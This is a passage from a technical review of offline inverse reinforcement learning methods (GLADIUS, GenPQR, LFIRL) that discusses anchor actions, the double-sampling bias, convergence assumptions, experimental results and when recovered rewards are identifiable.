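The true Q-function minimises both terms, so it also minimises their sum if the network can represent it. It is the only minimiser on the states the expert visits. Suppose a Q-function has the right softmax but is too high by c(s) in each state. The anchor equation then requires c(s) = γ E[c(s')]. The largest error is therefore at most γ times itself, so it must be zero. BiCQL-ML also combined a likelihood with a Bellman error, but its Bellman error had no known reward to fix the level of the Q-function in each state.

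### The double-sampling bias

The second term contains an average over next states, and a log usually records only one next state for each visit. Kang notes that one sample gives the right Bellman target on average, but that squaring breaks this. Let δ = r + γV(s') − Q(s,a) be the error computed from a recorded transition. The average of any squared quantity is its squared average plus its variance, and only V(s') varies here, so

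E[δ²] = (r + γ E[V(s')] − Q(s,a))² + γ² Var(V(s')).

The variance term depends on the environment and the Q-function, so more data do not remove it. The same error inflates IQ-Learn's squared penalty. Drawing two independent next states from the same state and action would solve the problem, because the product of their errors has the right average. Researchers therefore call it the double-sampling problem.

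Kang and colleagues instead train a second network, ζ(s,a), to predict V(s'). The best prediction is the average next value, and its mean squared error is exactly the variance, so they subtract that error from the loss:

E[(r + γV(s') − Q(s,a))² − γ²(V(s') − ζ(s,a))²].

Suppose the anchor action has a reward of 0 and leads with equal probability to a state with value 10 or one with value 0. With γ = 0.9, its correct Q-value is 4.5. The two possible errors are 4.5 and −4.5, so the uncorrected loss is 20.25 even though Q is right. The best prediction of the next state's value is ζ = 5, with a mean squared error of 25. Multiplying this error by γ² = 0.81 gives 20.25, and subtracting that from the uncorrected loss gives a corrected loss of zero.

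Training alternates between a gradient step on ζ with Q fixed and one on Q with ζ fixed. After training, the reward is r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γζ(s,a). When transitions are deterministic, the variance is zero and the method doesn't need ζ.

An inaccurate ζ makes the correction wrong. If ζ predicts 7 instead of 5 in the example, its mean squared error is 29, and the corrected loss falls to about −3.2. Until ζ improves, training can lower the loss further by pushing the next values away from 7.

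### What the convergence proof needs

Kang and colleagues prove that these alternating updates approach the true Q-function, although the loss is not convex. They show that the loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which means that the squared gradient is at least proportional to the gap between the loss and its minimum, so the gradient is zero only at a global minimum. With N transitions and T gradient steps, the average error in Q over the expert's visits falls like 1/√N plus, at best, 1/T^(1/4). Making the second term ten times smaller therefore takes 10,000 times as many steps.

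The guarantee mainly assumes that the network can represent the true Q-function and that training can adjust the network's output at each recorded state and action independently of the others. The second assumption requires at least as many weights as outputs. Sufficiently wide networks and linear models with suitable features satisfy it.

The largest experiment does not appear to. It has 80,000 training transitions, two actions and 100 random extra variables that make almost every state unique, so there are at least 160,000 outputs. Kang and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of ten units, which has only about 1,150 weights if each variable enters as a single number.

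The second assumption also undermines the correction when states are continuous, because each state-action pair then usually appears only once in the log. If the assumption holds for ζ as well, the best-fitting ζ reproduces every recorded V(s') exactly, which leaves no error to subtract, so the loss on the log is biased again. In practice, ζ has to average over similar pairs instead of memorising them. The proof is therefore less reassuring for continuous states than its rate suggests.

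### The bus engines again

The main experiments simulate a version of Rust's engine replacement problem. Mileage runs from 1 to 20. Each decision to maintain the engine costs an amount equal to the current mileage and adds between 1 and 4 to the mileage. Replacing the engine costs 5 and returns the mileage to 1. The discount factor is 0.95, and each simulated bus contributes 100 decisions.

The table shows the average percentage error of the estimated rewards over the recorded decisions. Kang and colleagues gave Rust's method and ML-IRL the true transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the reward. SAmQ merges similar states before solving for values, and its code ran out of memory on the larger datasets.

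| Simulated buses | Rust | ML-IRL | GLADIUS | SAmQ | IQ-Learn | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 4.92 | 114 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 1.55 | 113 | 72 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.12 | – | 119 | 46 |

Surprisingly, a neural network beats methods that are given the transitions and the form of the reward. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the data, which are concentrated at low mileages, where the network is very accurate. Their estimates for one run with 50 buses suggest another reason. GLADIUS's estimates for replacement are all within 0.1 per cent of the true −5, so replacement was evidently the anchor action, with its reward supplied. Rust's method had to estimate that reward and got −4.81. Replacements made up 443 of the 1,000 test decisions. On the other 557, GLADIUS was off by an average of 6.2 per cent and Rust's method by 3.5 per cent,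 so GLADIUS's lead came entirely from the action whose reward it was given.

In the reported run with 1,000 buses, GLADIUS was also more accurate on maintenance, with an error of 0.5 per cent compared with 1.2 per cent. Knowing the anchor reward helps here too, because that reward sets the level of every other estimate.

Replacement is also an easy anchor because it always returns the mileage to 1. The true next value is certain, so the anchor equation has no variance to correct. These results provide little evidence about the correction for double sampling, although ζ still has to average over random mileages to recover the maintenance rewards.

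IQ-Learn's errors exceed 100 per cent, which is the error from estimating every reward as zero. But neither IQ-Learn nor cloning used the anchor, so their errors show how they perform without that information and don't establish that a cloned policy is useless for reward recovery.

To test larger state spaces, Kang and colleagues added random variables that affect neither the reward nor the mileage. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS's error rose to 1.2 per cent with two such variables, 6.1 per cent with 20 and 11.4 per cent with 100. The last setting has about 10^130 possible states, far too many to store in a table. However, the reward still depends only on mileage and the action, so the experiment tests whether a network can ignore irrelevant inputs but not whether it can learn a complicated reward.

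The network also extrapolates poorly. In the run with 50 buses, the test data contain no maintenance decisions at mileage 10. GLADIUS estimated the reward there as −13.7. The true value is −10, and Rust's linear model gave −9.7.

For imitation, the anchor equation adds work without improving the policy, and Kang and colleagues predicted that cloning would do better. On Lunar Lander and Acrobot, cloning beat GLADIUS in eight of ten comparisons, though by less than the variation between episodes. Both methods matched the expert on CartPole.

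### Cloning first, then a correction for each state

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and colleagues, 2025) takes the problem that GLADIUS solves jointly and splits it into two stages. Its method, GenPQR, first estimates the expert's policy π with any classifier that outputs probabilities, then finds the reward by evaluating a fixed policy, a standard task in offline reinforcement learning.

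The derivation starts from the fact that log π(a|s) is itself a reward that explains the behaviour. Under this reward, the soft value is zero in every state, because the action probabilities sum to 1 and log 1 = 0. Every other reward that fits differs from it by shaping:

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s')].

Choosing Φ takes one known fact about each state. GenPQR accepts any known weighted average of the rewards,

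Σ_a μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s),

where the weights μ(a|s) sum to 1. Putting all the weight on one action gives an anchor action, which may differ from state to state. Averaging the shaping equation with these weights and rearranging gives

−Φ(s) = E_μ[log π(a|s)] − g(s) + γ E_μ[−Φ(s')].

This is the Bellman equation for an agent that follows μ and receives reward log π(a|s) − g(s) at each step. So −Φ is the value of the fixed policy μ, and computing it involves no policy optimisation.

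In the two-state world, suppose the analyst has no anchor action but has a second record, which gives the average reward in each state without showing which actions were taken. The averages are 0 in A and 0.84 in B. With the expert's policy as μ, the equation gives Φ(A) = 10.9 and Φ(B) = 11.7. The reward for staying in B is then log 0.844 + 11.7 − 0.9 × 11.7, which is 1, and the other three rewards are 0. Neither record would be enough alone. The averages, for example, do not show which action earned the reward.

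For large state spaces, GenPQR uses fitted Q-evaluation:

1. Start with Q = 0.
2. For every recorded transition, compute the target log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ μ(a'|s')Q(s',a').
3. Fit a new Q to these targets by regression, and return to step 2.
4. After the last round, compute r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ μ(a'|s)Q(s,a') + g(s).

The double-sampling bias does not arise, because the old Q stays fixed while the regression fits the new one. The variance of the next value adds only a constant to the loss, so the regression learns the average target.

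Repeated regression passes errors from each round to the next, and Kang and colleagues point out that such methods can diverge even with unlimited data and a simple function class that contains the right answer. The guarantee for GenPQR therefore requires the function class to represent, at least approximately, the target computed from any function in the class, not only the final Q. GenPQR can also need many regressions, despite the "few regressions" in the paper's title. With γ = 0.99, it takes about as many rounds as solving the soft Bellman equation by repeated sweeps.

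### How the error depends on the anchor

Van der Laan and colleagues bound the average error of the recovered reward over the logged states and actions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

√(C_μ C_cov)/(1 − γ) · (ε + √(d_Q/n) + √(d_π/(pn))).

Here n is the number of transitions, d_Q and d_π measure the complexity of the two function classes, and ε measures how far the first class falls short of representing its own targets. p is the smallest probability of any action, and the policy estimate is less reliable when p is small. C_μ is the largest ratio of μ(a|s) to π(a|s), and C_cov describes how well the log covers the states that μ would visit.

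If the expert takes the anchor action only 1 per cent of the time, C_μ is 100. C_cov contains the same ratio, so the factor in front is at least 100/(1 − γ). If μ is the expert's own policy, C_μ is 1. An average outcome for each state can therefore be much easier to use than the reward of an action the expert rarely takes.

Experiments in a synthetic environment from DeepPQR support this. DeepPQR, a 2020 method by Geng and colleagues, also combines neural networks with an anchor action, but it fits the anchor's values only to transitions in which the expert took that action. With a rare anchor action and 200 logged trajectories, GenPQR's mean squared reward error was 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR. With a more common anchor and 2,500 trajectories, the errors were 0.60 and 0.70. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5, because GenPQR also uses transitions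 from the other actions.

In another test with 20 actions, van der Laan and colleagues added a separate sample of states and outcomes without actions. With 5,000 such trajectories, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with an anchor action. With 100, the extra sample made no clear difference. All the comparisons use deterministic transitions, so they do not test how well the regressions average over random outcomes.

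### Loop-free IRL: learning the slope of Q

Robot actions are usually continuous, so an analyst cannot count how often the expert chose each one. GenPQR can instead use an estimated probability density. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses only the slope of that density. Chen also led the work on PIRO, which still alternated between updating the reward and the policy.

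Their method, LFIRL, begins with a diffusion policy, a network that learns to turn random noise into expert actions by removing the noise step by step. To do this, the network has to learn in which direction a slightly wrong action should move to become more typical of the expert. That direction is the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the action. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) and V does not depend on the action,

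∇_a log π(a|s) = ∇_a Q(s,a).

Suppose an expert's steering angle follows a normal distribution with a mean of 2 degrees and a standard deviation of 1. The slope of log π at angle a is 2 − a, so Q must be −(a − 2)²/2 + b(s). The slope determines the best angle and how quickly other angles get worse, but not b(s), which describes how good the state itself is.

The method has three stages:

1. Train a Q-network to match the slope from the diffusion policy and to score expert actions above nearby ones by a set margin. Then estimate V by regression, using actions from a reference policy.
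2. Keep these networks fixed and learn the offset b(s). Training makes the implied reward, Q(s,a) + b(s) − γ(V(s') + b(s')), as small as possible in squared size, with a further penalty on b. It also pulls Q + b towards zero in absorbing states, where the episode has ended and no more reward is possible. A further regression then fits V to the adjusted Q.
3. Train a reward network on Q(s,a) − γV(s') for each recorded transition.

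Each stage runs once. Chen and colleagues compared the method's training time with that of eight others under the same step budget. The times are in hours and include training the diffusion policy.

| Task | LFIRL | Fastest other method |
|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.43 | 1.38 (AIRL) |
| Medium maze | 1.07 | 2.65 (DRAIL) |
| Large maze | 1.80 | 3.05 (DRAIL) |
| Kitchen | 1.87 | 3.33 (DRAIL) |
| Pushing a block | 0.62 | 1.57 (AIRL) |
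| Turning a pen | 1.71 | 3.79 (CLARE) |

DRAIL is an adversarial method that uses a diffusion model as its discriminator. Offline ML-IRL took 6.83 hours on the kitchen task, so using logged data does not by itself make a method fast. But these are the times needed to obtain a reward, and the online methods have also trained a policy by then. A user of LFIRL who wants a policy still has to run reinforcement learning once.

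Chen and colleagues also measured the Pearson correlation between the recovered and true rewards on the same states and actions. Averaged over the six tasks, it was 0.77 for LFIRL, 0.69 for ML-IRL, 0.66 for AIRL, 0.53 for IQ-Learn and 0.47 for Offline ML-IRL. LFIRL had the highest correlation on every task except pushing a block.

### How much of the reward does LFIRL recover?

Many offsets fit the demonstrations equally well, and the second stage has to choose one. It mainly favours offsets that keep the squared reward small, much like IQ-Learn's penalty, but nothing in the expert's behaviour supports that preference. Absorbing states do provide information, but only about the states where episodes end. The stage also squares a quantity computed from one recorded next state, which reintroduces the double-sampling bias when transitions are random.

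Removing the offset lowered performance in the ablation study, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that calibration matters for a reliable reward. Calibration does matter for training, but the result doesn't establish that the chosen offset is the true one. Rewards with different offsets differ only by shaping, so an offset that improves results in the original environment has probably made the reward easier to learn from or reduced approximation errors.

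High correlation doesn't prove that the offset is correct either. The rewards that IQ-Learn's penalty selected in the two-state world have a correlation of 0.94 with the true rewards, yet they failed when the door out of A became unreliable. The shaped reward with Φ(B) = 10 has a correlation of only 0.11, even though it works perfectly in the original world.

The maze results show a similar gap between correlation and usefulness. Chen and colleagues trained new policies on the recovered rewards in the original mazes. With the default settings, the policies succeeded 98 per cent of the time in the small maze, 39 per cent in the medium one and 31 per cent in the large one. Yet the large maze had the highest correlation, 0.84. The failures could come from errors in the reward or from the difficulty of exploring a large maze, and the reported scores do not separate the two.

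The theory does not determine the margin in the first stage either. Success in the small maze was 98 per cent with a margin of 1, but 57 per cent with 0.5 and 61 per cent with 2. Someone with only logged data would have no success rate to guide the choice.

Besides demonstrations, LFIRL needs data from the reference policy. Random actions are easy to collect in a simulator, but a hospital has no log of random treatments. The choice of reference also changes the results. On walker, a uniform reference led to a return of 4933 and a Gaussian one to 4722. On hopper, the Gaussian reference did better, with a return of 3868 against 3414 for the uniform one.

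The number of demonstrations ranged from 19 in the kitchen to 2,000 in each maze, and performance fell when Chen and colleagues kept only half or a quarter of them. They ran all the comparisons themselves, and the same baseline has scored very differently in different papers, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The saving from removing the loop is easier to believe because it follows from the design.

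### When does anyone know an anchor reward?

Some uses of a recovered reward, such as comparing policies, do not need an anchor. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that if the expert is soft-optimal and the dynamics and discount factor stay the same, using log π(a|s) as the reward gives the true difference in value between any two policies. A cloned expert policy and a method for policy evaluation are therefore enough for the comparison.

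The same reasoning applies to a change in incentives, such as a new payment. Adding the payment to log π(a|s) and solving for a new policy gives the same answer as adding it to the true reward, because the two totals still differ only by shaping. The analyst only has to express the payment in the reward's units. Kang and colleagues argue that cloning cannot predict how customers would respond to a new payment, but this is true only of the cloned policy itself.

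An anchor action is needed when the dynamics or the discount factor change. Economists typically choose doing nothing, keeping the status quo or leaving the market, and set the reward for that action to zero. This assumption is most plausible when leaving ends the agent's involvement. For example, a firm that has closed earns nothing more from that market, whatever its state was before.

Doing nothing is a less reliable anchor for a patient. Suppose that waiting has a reward of 0 for a healthy patient and −5 for a sick one, who stays sick without treatment. Treating a sick patient has a reward of −7, which includes an extra penalty of 2 for the treatment, but it cures the patient for good. An analyst who assumes that waiting always has a reward of zero, with γ = 0.9, recovers a reward of 43 for treating a sick patient. The recovered reward fits the physician's choices perfectly because it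 differs from the true reward only by shaping, with Φ = 50 in the sick state. If the disease then becomes resistant and the treatment stops working, an agent trained on the recovered reward will treat the patient forever, collecting 43 each time, even though it should wait under the true reward.

Outcome data can replace an assumed anchor, as in GenPQR's second sample, but only if the recorded outcome is what the expert cared about. Survival rates, for example, omit the pain and expense that a physician may also have weighed. The outcome must also be in the same units as the reward. Choices determine the reward only relative to the expert's randomness, so an outcome measured in months of life needs a conversion factor that can't be estimated from the choices. An anchor reward of zero needs no conversion because zero is the same in any unit.

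An analyst can't detect a false anchor from the demonstrations, but could if the reward of a second action were known. The analyst would use one action to recover the reward and check the result against the other's known reward. In the patient example, knowing that the reward for treatment is 2 lower than the reward for waiting would have revealed the error, because the recovered reward for treatment is 43 higher.
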